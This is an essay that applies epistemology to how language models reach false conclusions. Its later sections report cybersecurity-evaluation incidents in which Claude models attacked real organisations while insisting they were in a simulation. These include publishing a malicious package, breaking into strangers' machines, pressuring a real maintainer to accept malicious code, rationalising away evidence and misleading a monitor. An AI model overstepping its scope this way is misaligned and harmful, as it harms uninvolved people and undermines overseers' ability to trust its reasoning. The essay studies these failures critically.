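# When coherent reasoning leads AI systems to false conclusions

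## The basic ideas: coherence, best explanation, grounding and defeaters

A line of reasoning can be coherent at every step and still reach a false conclusion. Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, a field called epistemology, have long debated how much support a set of claims gains from fitting together. The terms of that debate also apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. These systems write orderly explanations of what they are doing, and people act on those explanations.

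Suppose an online shop asks a model why last night's sales report shows half the usual number of orders. The model can read the shop's server log and customer mail. It finds that a software update was installed at six in the evening, that a database warning followed a few minutes later, and that two customers complained about the checkout page. It concludes that orders fell because the update broke the checkout, and it recommends removing the update. This explanation is coherent but false, because orders were normal and the report covered only twelve hours instead of twenty-four after someone changed its schedule. The payment records would have shown that orders were normal, but the model never opened them.

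The model's account has a good deal of coherence, which is the degree to which claims are consistent and support or explain one another. A claim can support another without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a man named John: he was at the scene of a robbery, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows from the other two, but each is more probable if the others are true.

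A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities come from training, first on a very large body of human writing and then on feedback that favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Current models usually write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, in the same way before they answer or act.

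A language model can easily produce sentences that fit together, because its own earlier sentences are part of its input at every step. Once it has written that the checkout broke, further sentences about a broken checkout become more probable. But the evidence it needs to find out whether the checkout broke may be in records that nobody has opened. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. It argues that training on what people find compelling favours lovely explanations. This is one of several pressures on a model. A model rewarded when its code passes a test, for example, is also under some pressure from outside the text.

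### Justified belief and the regress of reasons

A justified belief is one in good standing, but philosophers disagree about what that requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, some tie it to how likely the belief is to be true, some to how likely it is to be knowledge, and some to whether the person formed or holds it responsibly. Laurence BonJour connected responsibility with truth in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (1978), where a responsible believer is roughly one who accepts all and only those beliefs that there is good reason to think true. A standard of justification would be pointless if meeting it gave no reason to expect a belief to be true.

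These terms can be applied to language models without settling the dispute over whether the models have beliefs. Chacón Sartori applies them to the observable properties of a model's outputs and leaves inner experience aside. "Belief" can likewise mean a conclusion that a model states and acts on.

Reasons bring a difficulty with them. The model holds that customers could not pay because it holds that the checkout broke. It holds that the checkout broke because of the warning in the log, and it reads the warning in that way because of something it holds about database warnings in general. Every reason seems to call for another. BonJour lists four ways in which such a chain could turn out:

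- It stops at beliefs for which nobody has any justification.
- It runs on for ever.
- It comes round in a circle.
- It stops at beliefs that are justified, but do not owe their justification to other beliefs.

A chain of reasons that ends in an arbitrary belief justifies nothing. Some philosophers defend the endless chain, a view called infinitism (see the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*), but it seems to require an ordinary person to hold infinitely many beliefs. Most of the debate has been about the other two options.

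Foundationalism is the view that the chain stops at justified beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines these basic beliefs as ones whose justification doesn't depend on any other belief, and on which all other justified beliefs ultimately depend. Foundationalists in the tradition of Descartes wanted basic beliefs to be self-evident. Others ask for much less, perhaps only that experience gives a belief some initial support, which later evidence can overturn.

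BonJour thought that even the modest version failed, and the argument is short. Suppose a belief B is basic because it has some feature, say that it reports what the believer plainly sees. The feature had better be a reason to think B true, or else it cannot justify anything. So this argument has to be a good one:

1. B has the feature.
2. Beliefs with the feature are highly likely to be true.
3. Therefore B is highly likely to be true.

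B is a claim about the world, and pure thought does not establish particular facts about the world, so at least one of the two premises must be a further empirical belief. If the believer has to grasp the premises to be justified in believing B, then B depends on that further belief and is not basic.

One way out is to stop requiring the believer to grasp anything. On these "externalist" views, a belief needs only a reliable, law-like connection to the facts, even if the believer is unaware of it. BonJour answers that such a believer is like a thermometer. An observer who knows that a thermometer is accurate can learn the temperature from it. An observer who knows that the believer is reliable can likewise learn from the belief, but this gives the believer no reason to think the belief is true.

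### BonJour's coherentism and the isolation objection

Coherentism takes the remaining option, the circle. It holds that beliefs are justified by cohering with other beliefs, and BonJour's 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* is one of its fullest defences. Coherentism is a theory about justification, and most modern coherentists do not say that coherence makes a belief true. It is a minority position among epistemologists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*.

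BonJour answered the circularity objection by denying that justification is linear. It looks linear in everyday conversation, where someone asked why the checkout broke gives a reason, and perhaps a reason for that reason, and soon reaches something nobody present doubts. But when the whole body of beliefs is in question, Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, reports four stages: the particular belief follows from others in the system; the system as a whole is coherent; the system is justified because it is coherent; and the particular belief is justified by its place in the system.

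For BonJour, a coherent system of beliefs must be logically consistent. It should also be free of probabilistic clashes, such as believing something while also believing it to be extremely improbable. Coherence increases with the number and strength of the inferences that connect the beliefs, and decreases when the system divides into unconnected parts or contains anomalies that nothing in it explains. The model's story about the shop does well by these measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that BonJour gave little guidance on how to weigh them against one another, which matters when two systems each do better on a different measure.

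Nothing so far requires observation. BonJour saw this and built observation into the theory through what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which come to a person without inference. For example, someone looks at a desk and immediately believes there is a red book on it. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, explains how such a belief is justified. The believer reasons that this is a spontaneous visual belief about the colour of a medium-sized object, that the light and distance are normal, and that spontaneous beliefs of this kind are very likely to be true in such conditions, so there is probably a red book on the desk. The same reasoning is not available for a figure glimpsed in a hall of mirrors, because the conditions are wrong. Although the world causes the belief, its justification comes entirely from other beliefs,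 including beliefs about one's own reliability.

BonJour then made this a condition on every system. Under his Observation Requirement, a body of beliefs about the world can be justified only if it counts some spontaneous beliefs as likely to be true. In principle, observation should be able to confirm or refute any claim in the system that is not a matter of pure thought.

The requirement was meant to answer the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so if justification requires only coherence, a system of beliefs might be justified while being, in BonJour's words as Hauptli quotes them, "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe". A related objection is that for any coherent system, there could be others that are just as coherent but contradict it. For example, a story in which a rival shop held a sale last night and drew the customers away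 could be made as coherent as the story about the update.

The Observation Requirement is meant to keep a system in touch with the world, but critics found it ambiguous. *Coherentism Discomposed* distinguishes two readings. On one, the requirement is compatible with coherentism but does not guarantee any input from experience. On the other, it guarantees that input, but the theory is no longer coherentist. BonJour came to agree that coherentism could not escape this dilemma. In BonJour (1997), *Haack on Justification and Experience*, he concedes that a coherentist system can contain what looks like input with nothing to ensure that it is real. A made-up system can include the claim that its observations occurred spontaneously and have a good track record. He had earlier replied that a made-up system would not stay coherent if somebody really believed it and applied it, because the predicted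 observations would fail to occur. But to tell whether they occur, the believer must be aware of their own beliefs as they arise, and that awareness would itself have to count as evidence from outside the web of coherence. BonJour still thought that the correct theory would have a large coherentist component.

A model's transcript can contain both real input and text that only looks like input. One line may be the output of a program that opened the payment records, while another may be the model's own claim that the records confirm its view. Both can fit the model's explanation equally well.

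### Grounding

A conclusion is grounded when it depends on the relevant evidence and would change if that evidence changed. A grounded conclusion can still be false, because good evidence sometimes misleads. A lucky guess is true without being grounded. Chacón Sartori uses the word more narrowly, for an explanation whose stated cause matches the measurable changes.

The definition depends on what would happen if the evidence were different, so one can sometimes test whether it is met by changing the evidence. Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence, to see what changes. An engineer could edit the shop's log to show the update going in at nine this morning, after the report had run, and restart the model from there. If the model still named the update as the cause just as often, its conclusion would not have depended on the time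 of the update, however prominently its explanation had featured that time.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols a system manipulates could mean anything to it without the senses and actions that tie human concepts to things. Solving it would not settle whether a particular conclusion is grounded in the sense used here, because even a person who understands their own words can hold a conclusion without regard to the evidence.

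### Inference to the best explanation

The model reached its conclusion from its clues by inference to the best explanation, which detectives and doctors also use. This means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of two friends, Tim and Harry, whose friendship ended after a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and we conclude that they have made up. We accept this conclusion because it would explain the jogging, even though it does not follow logically and we have no relevant statistics to support it. Similarly, the nineteenth-century astronomers Adams and Leverrier inferred the existence of an eighth planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers later found Neptune.

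The older name for this reasoning is abduction, a word coined by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* quotes his pattern for it, in which someone notices a surprising fact and sees that it would not be surprising at all if a certain hypothesis were true. This gives them some reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true, which is weaker than accepting it. Peirce thought abduction belonged to the stage of inquiry where people come up with hypotheses, which they would test later. He also doesn't mention a *best* explanation in this pattern.

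Comparison with rivals is central to Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation". In a passage quoted in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Harman argues that several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, and that one must be able to reject all the others before one is entitled to infer that any of them is true. He says only briefly how to choose between them, presumably by asking which is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and which explains more. These criteria have remained hard to make precise, and the best hypothesis anyone has thought of may still be a poor one, as in the shop, where nobody had thought of a short report.

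The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose a couple of complaints about the checkout arrive on 90 per cent of nights when the checkout is broken, and on 60 per cent of nights when it works. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, we multiply the prior odds by this ratio. If the odds of a broken checkout were 1 to 10 before anyone read the complaints, they are now 1.5 to 10, and the probability has risen from about 9 per cent to about 13 per cent. The complaints are therefore only weak evidence for the model's story, even though they fit it very well.

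### Defeaters

If we learn that Tim and Harry used to be business partners and still have money matters to settle, we can no longer infer from their jogging together that they are friends, even though they did have the row and did go jogging. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can undermine a conclusion without showing that any premise is false. Deductive proof is different, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid proof must also reject at least one premise.

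A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which his *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates with an example about swans. Someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that not all swans are white. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the belief is false. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater for the belief that not all swans are white. It is a reason to think that Herbert's statement does not support that belief, whether or not the belief is true. Herbert may still be right by accident, but his statement no longer counts against the original conclusion that all swans are white, so that conclusion is justified again.

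The model could have found both kinds of defeater. The payment records showed normal takings for the evening, which rebuts the claim that customers could not pay. The report's settings showed that it covered twelve hours. This undercuts the step from a low count to a fall in orders, and would even if the checkout had, by coincidence, broken.

Some defeaters leave a person with no belief either way. In another of Pollock's examples, someone is in a windowless room when two people she trusts equally come in. One says that it is raining outside, and the other says that it is not. It is reasonable for her to hold no opinion about the rain until she has more evidence.

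Defeater-sensitivity is the disposition to notice defeaters and to change one's conclusions and actions to fit them. A model can notice a defeater and still fail to respond to it. For example, it might read the report's settings, write in its chain of thought that the period looks short, add that the update is still the likely cause, and remove the update. It might also correct its conclusion but remove the update anyway, in which case it fails later, when it acts.

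### Reasons held and reasons stated

A person can have excellent reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. For example, a juror may hear conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty but be convinced only by the defendant's face. Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* distinguishes having justification to believe something from justifiedly believing it. The juror has justification to believe the defendant is guilty, but doesn't justifiedly believe it because the belief isn't based on the evidence. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons a person actually holds it for, which may differ from the reasons they state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most philosophers think a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, but that this isn't enough because the reason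 may be bad.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. One answer is that the reason must cause the belief, though Bondy (2017) notes in *Epistemic basing relation* that a reason can cause a belief in a roundabout way without the belief being based on it. Other accounts appeal to whether the reason seems good to the believer, or to what the believer would say if asked to defend the belief. On a dispositional account, roughly, a belief is based on a reason if the believer would be disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason.

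For a language model, these accounts call for different evidence. We can read what the model would say in defence of its conclusion. Testing whether it would drop the conclusion if it lost the reason requires something like resampling, which here means deleting the database warning and running the model again. The result needs careful interpretation, because a conclusion that rests on two reasons, each sufficient by itself, will survive the removal of either.

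### Confabulation, lies, errors and hallucinations

Now suppose the shop's owner asks the model how it ruled out other causes, and the model replies that it compared last night's payments with those of the night before, although it made no such comparison. The reply is plausible, since a careful investigator would have compared them, and the model may not be trying to mislead anyone. Confabulation is a plausible, seemingly sincere account produced without the evidence or access that would support it, and without intent to deceive. The word comes from neurology. Chacón Sartori, drawing on the philosopher William Hirstein, describes patients with certain brain lesions who explain their own behaviour fluently, confidently and wrongly, and who believe what they say; healthy people do something similar when asked about their choices.

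A lie requires an intention to deceive. The sentence about the payments would read the same with or without that intention, so telling whether it is a lie takes evidence beyond the sentence.

Simple error is more ordinary than confabulation. If the model had opened the payment records and misread a total, it could have corrected the mistake by reading them again. It can't recheck the confabulated comparison this way because it never looked at the records in the first place.

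"Hallucination" is a looser and more popular word than "confabulation". People who work with language models use it for almost any fluent output that is false or unsupported by the sources, such as a court case that never took place, a wrong date of birth, or a log entry that does not exist. The word describes a fault in the output but gives little indication of how it arose. A wrong date of birth by itself explains nothing, so it would be odd to call it a confabulation. An invented log entry becomes part of a confabulation when the model gives it as the reason for its conclusion. A confabulation can also happen to be true. Even if last night's payments did match those of the night before to the penny, the model had no grounds for reporting a comparison it never made.

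## The models that took the real internet for a simulation

The model in the shop example went wrong because it never opened the payment records. In 2026, several Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, read the decisive evidence, sometimes at great length, but interpreted it to fit a false explanation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases from capture-the-flag exercises, which AI companies use to measure how well a model can hack. Testers hide a piece of secret information (the flag) on a machine in a practice network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. In all three cases, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other. The prompt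 didn't limit where the models could look for the flag, and they ended up attacking real organisations' systems.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Mythos 5 noted at action 81 of the run that the registry's defences against bots looked like the real internet. At action 82 it wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be a real attack and not okay, then added that it was fairly confident the internet around it was simulated. It never seriously reconsidered the question. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

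An unreleased model, which Anthropic calls its internal research model, checked more carefully. Its practice target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model went looking for it. It tested whether the internet it had reached was real, wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about this, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It reasoned that the machines next to its old target must therefore be practice targets for other contestants, and it broke into one of them. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

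Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, made a different mistake. It saw that it had reached the website of a real company, whose name nearly matched that of the fictional company in the exercise. It assumed the real company was taking part, and in four runs it carried on with the attack.

### Anthropic's two readings of the incidents

In July Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how far a model acts as its developers intend). The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they came across were simulations.

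The models had good reasons to think they were in a simulation. The people running the exercise had told them so, and contestants normally take the organisers' word for it. Realistic detail was weak evidence against this, because the builders of these exercises include it on purpose to learn what a model could do in a real network. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are also simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will often be right. And because the task was to attack something, attacking a computer was not in itself a reason for alarm.

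By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what the models said they believed. It now identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that favour what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to press on with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic was assessing the same events as in July, but had since run experiments on them, many by resampling.

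### The same evidence, with and without the story

In the simplest experiment, Anthropic took each tool output (the text a program returns when a model uses it) from the Mythos 5 run and showed it to a fresh instance of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. It asked each instance whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances called 79% of the outputs signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled what it saw as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions, and didn't address whether it was real or simulated in the other 27%.

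The research model did better, at least while it was deliberating. Fresh instances judged that 66% of the evidence from that stretch pointed to the real internet. The original instance had judged that 31% did, that 38% pointed to a simulation and that 24% was ambiguous, and it had taken no position on the rest. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model again concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

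These comparisons are imperfect. The researchers put the question to the fresh instances, whereas nobody had put it to the originals. That can't explain much for Mythos 5, which took a position on nearly three-quarters of the outputs, almost always the same one. The fresh instances also hadn't read the prompt, and a model whose prompt mentions a simulation should be slower to conclude that it isn't in one. But this affects the model's overall conclusion, not whether a particular output is evidence for or against a simulation. A genuine security certificate is some evidence for the real internet even to someone who remains nearly sure they are in a simulation. Mythos 5 had hundreds of opportunities to write that an output looked real but that it still thought it was in a simulation.

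*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier and much smaller version of this finding. The researchers gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models tended to get wrong in the first word of the answer. For example, a model might say that a prime number was not prime, then support this with factors that don't multiply to the number. When each model was shown its false supporting claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The paper calls this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an early error and then makes further errors that it would not otherwise have made. The errors in that study were a sentence or two of bad arithmetic, whereas Mythos 5 settled on its error at action 82 and was still acting on it about 1,800 actions later.

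### What the replica hypothesis costs

The hypothesis that something is a simulation can fit any evidence if the simulation is good enough. This doesn't make it a good explanation, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose the model could be in one of three places: an ordinary simulation, meaning a practice network with a few imitation services; a full replica of the internet; or the real internet. Because the prompt mentions a simulation, let the starting probability be 0.989 for the ordinary simulation and 0.01 for the real internet. A full replica would be an enormous thing to build for one exercise, so let its starting probability be 0.001. These numbers are made up, but the point doesn't depend much on them.

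Suppose ten independent signs then appear, such as a genuine certificate or a familiar website with its usual contents, and each is three times as likely in a replica or on the real internet as in an ordinary simulation. Each sign multiplies the weights of the last two hypotheses by 3, so ten signs multiply them by 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049. The weights become 0.989, 59.049 and 590.49. Dividing each by their total, about 650.5, gives the probabilities in the last column.

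| Hypothesis | No signs | 3 signs | 5 signs | 10 signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 98.9% | 77% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Full replica | 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| Real internet | 1% | 21% | 66% | 91% |

Ten signs are enough to rule out the ordinary simulation. They don't rule out the replica, because it would contain whatever is on the real internet, but for the same reason they don't favour it over the real internet. The replica started out ten times less probable than the real internet and remains so after all ten signs.

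The easiest way for a model to see ten such signs and stay sure that it is in a simulation is to use the word "simulation" for two hypotheses. At first the word means an ordinary simulation, which the prompt makes very probable. As the signs arrive, it comes to mean the replica, which predicts them. If the model gives the replica the ordinary simulation's 99% prior, it stays 99% sure however many signs it sees, because the replica predicts each sign as well as the real internet does. Both models' reasoning looks a lot like this from the outside, though nobody has shown that they compute anything of the kind.

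The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which of them to give up. W. V. Quine extended the point to beliefs in general in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that we can keep any statement "come what may" if we change enough of the others. The claim that the environment is a simulation predicts crude imitations only if we also assume that the simulation is modest. When the imitations turn out not to be crude, a model can drop that assumption and keep the claim. Mythos 5 did this when it found a number of real internet domains and wrote that the simulated internet was very elaborate.

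Adding an assumption to rescue a theory is not wrong in itself. Leverrier was one of the astronomers who reconciled the orbit of Uranus with Newton's theory by inferring another planet, Neptune, which was then found. He later tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from Newton's predictions, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed, Vulcan, and general relativity eventually explained the discrepancy. Anyone who rescues a theory this way has to accept that the extra assumption makes it less probable at the outset, and then test the assumption. Mythos 5 did neither. According to Anthropic, after reaching the internet it ran no systematic test of whether its environment was real.

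The research model did look for evidence. It received one reply in 0.155 seconds, which it considered far too fast for a real round trip, and it found that a well-known public file store was missing. This is the right sort of evidence to look for, because it isn't equally likely in a replica and on the real internet. A single sign that was thirty times more likely in a replica would turn odds of 10 to 1 against the replica into 3 to 1 in its favour, so the hypothesis was worth testing. The model went wrong in how it weighed the results. When a researcher later suggested that it had treated signs of simulation as decisive and explained away signs that the environment was real, it conceded at least some bias in every response, and in 28% of responses it also concluded that the environment was real. However, the question was leading, and models tend to agree with people.

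The table also overstates the case against the models in one respect, because it treats the signs as independent, and real signs seldom are. Anyone who copied one certificate would probably copy them all, so ten certificates may be worth only two or three independent signs. With three, the probability that the models were on the real internet is 21%. Even so, a one-in-five chance of attacking strangers is a very good reason not to publish malware. Caution can be the right policy for someone who still mostly believes their misleading instructions, whether or not that belief is justified.

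### After the model had committed itself

Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as it collected evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic measured this by pausing the transcript at many points, inserting a question about possible real-world effects, and sampling the model's answers. At around action 70, shortly after it had settled on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of answers. The figure stayed near 60% until about action 170 and had dropped to about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero from around action 870 and was still close to zero at around action 1,400, when the package went out.

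The fall at action 870 coincides with a compaction, one of the points in a long run when software replaces the transcript with a summary to keep the text within the model's limit. After the second compaction, near action 1,690, the rate jumped back to about 40% before settling at around 30%. A compaction changes the text the model reads without adding new information about the world, but apparently that was enough to shift the model's answers a long way in either direction.

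Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when assured that its answer was a private note no operator would read (27% of answers, against 13% for an ordinary question). It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% against 17%), but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

When the model did admit some chance of real harm, usually a low one, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and declared that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. It had learned nothing about the target between the two answers, but the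 lower number was a more convenient reply to the question.

In the last of these experiments, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 near the points where it had taken harmful actions and inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing in the text, it stopped 90% of the time, but the rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two models. A scope reminder gives the model a reason to stop whether or not the internet is real, though it isn't evidence on that question.

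### Whether the stated belief guided the action

So far, the models seem to have misbehaved because they misread the evidence. If so, correcting their belief should have corrected their behaviour. Anthropic tested this by resampling Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still looking around and had done no harm, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers edited the preceding output to make the environment look either more real or more fake, then let the model run for five turns.

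At action 67, the realistic version raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its stated view therefore did respond to evidence that was plain enough, but its behaviour hardly changed. Whichever version it had read, it acted outside the practice network in about 45% of runs from action 67 and in 74% to 89% of runs from action 58. In one run it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

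The dispositional test for whether a belief is based on a given reason also works for actions. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have held back once it began to doubt this. It mostly didn't, so its claim that the internet was simulated seems less like the reason for the attack than something it said while carrying it out.

That conclusion would be premature, because one intervention did work. The researchers added a line to the tool output saying that the system at the other end was a live host on the public internet and not a copy. After that, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the idea of a simulation did affect the model's behavior. My best guess at reconciling the two results is that the idea could have this effect even if Mythos 5 did not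 think a simulation was likely.

 It needed only some reading of the evidence on which it could carry on, and the flat statement left none.

The research model showed a similar pattern. It had stopped its attack when it came across the real company's name, which looked like the one good result of the July report. But when Anthropic resampled the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never did when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. It backed off every time when they started its reasoning with a sentence saying that the situation was real.

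Both models also had an impossible task and no way out of it, which gave them a reason to accept any explanation that made the next target permissible. When the researchers showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it left those systems alone but always began to search for other targets that might be simulated. When they gave it a command for ending the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it used the command in every run within four turns of finding its target gone. A fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, is consistent with this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine. It never described its environment as simulated,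 but assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, did act on its false belief. When asked, it said that its target was a real operating company 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. It based its claim of authorisation on being able to reach the company's website from the exercise network and on the names matching. Both are weak evidence, because a misconfigured network would make the site reachable whether or not the company had given permission, and the names could match by coincidence in either case.

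Anthropic resampled this run too. Opus 4.7 originally engaged with the real site in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years left the figure at about 67%, as expected, because the model already believed the company was real. Adding a notice on the site that prohibited access lowered it to about 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore responded to evidence against its belief that it was authorised, but it rarely looked for any. It raised the question of ownership or authorisation in 1.5% of re-runs. When a researcher asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

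Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, with weaker results. One tool produces a plain English description of a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the description suggested that something was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool, which compares activations with those that typically precede a given word, found traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, against 8.2% in comparable text. These results may hint at doubts that Mythos 5 didn't write down, but the first tool can produce false descriptions, and the difference found by the second is small. Some descriptions mentioned the model building a justification for continuing, but they may only summarize what it was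 writing at the time. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own, and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The model's stated reasoning also persuaded an automated monitor that the environment was simulated.

### The British test and its catalogue of bad reasons

A second set of incidents occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had enabled internet access deliberately, whereas the earlier incidents involved a misconfigured connection. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and pressured its maintainer, a real developer unconnected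 to the test, to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's own inquiry, published in October. The researchers started from the compaction summary that the model would have had just before it submitted the code. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so the model was receiving its own conclusion as input, where it read like an established fact. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

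They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section whose heading told it not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25 runs. This is a starker version of Anthropic's result, with the same model acting wrongly on the same information that it had judged correctly when asked.

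Five of the other six models in the comparison showed some gap of this kind, but its size depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 still showed a clear gap.

In AISI's study, Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and collected 15 types of justification that they judged to be clearly invalid. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the target was planted. But human developers who use such assistants also keep these files, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the file is almost no evidence of a planted target.

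Another argument, which appeared in 21% of responses, was that the project fitted the theme of the exercise. It fitted because Mythos 5 had found it by searching for projects that matched the theme. In 34% of responses, the model reasoned that an exercise must have a reliable solution, that a solution could not depend on a stranger, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In about 1% of responses, Mythos 5 cited agreement between independent sources as a sign of a high-quality simulation, although such agreement is, if anything, evidence against a simulation.

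Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" for two reasons. Mythos 5 produced more invalid justifications than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid justification also supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. I give the second reason less weight.

The maintainer was real, so there was sound evidence for that conclusion, and we would expect most of the bad arguments to support the opposite one even without a motive. The first ground is harder to explain without a motive, and so is the gap between what the model said and what it did.

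### Training and the newer models

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the habit and found no single cause. Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, typically when a model acknowledged a rule and then argued that the tests wouldn't check it or that a shortcut technically complied with it. The rate did not rise during training, which is evidence against the rewards directly teaching biased reasoning.

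In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that it was in a simulation. It was right about the simulation in those episodes, which lends some support to the July defence, since the model had practised the inference where it was true. But it had also practised going from "this is simulated" to "so anything goes", which is dangerous in any model that can't reliably tell a simulation from reality.

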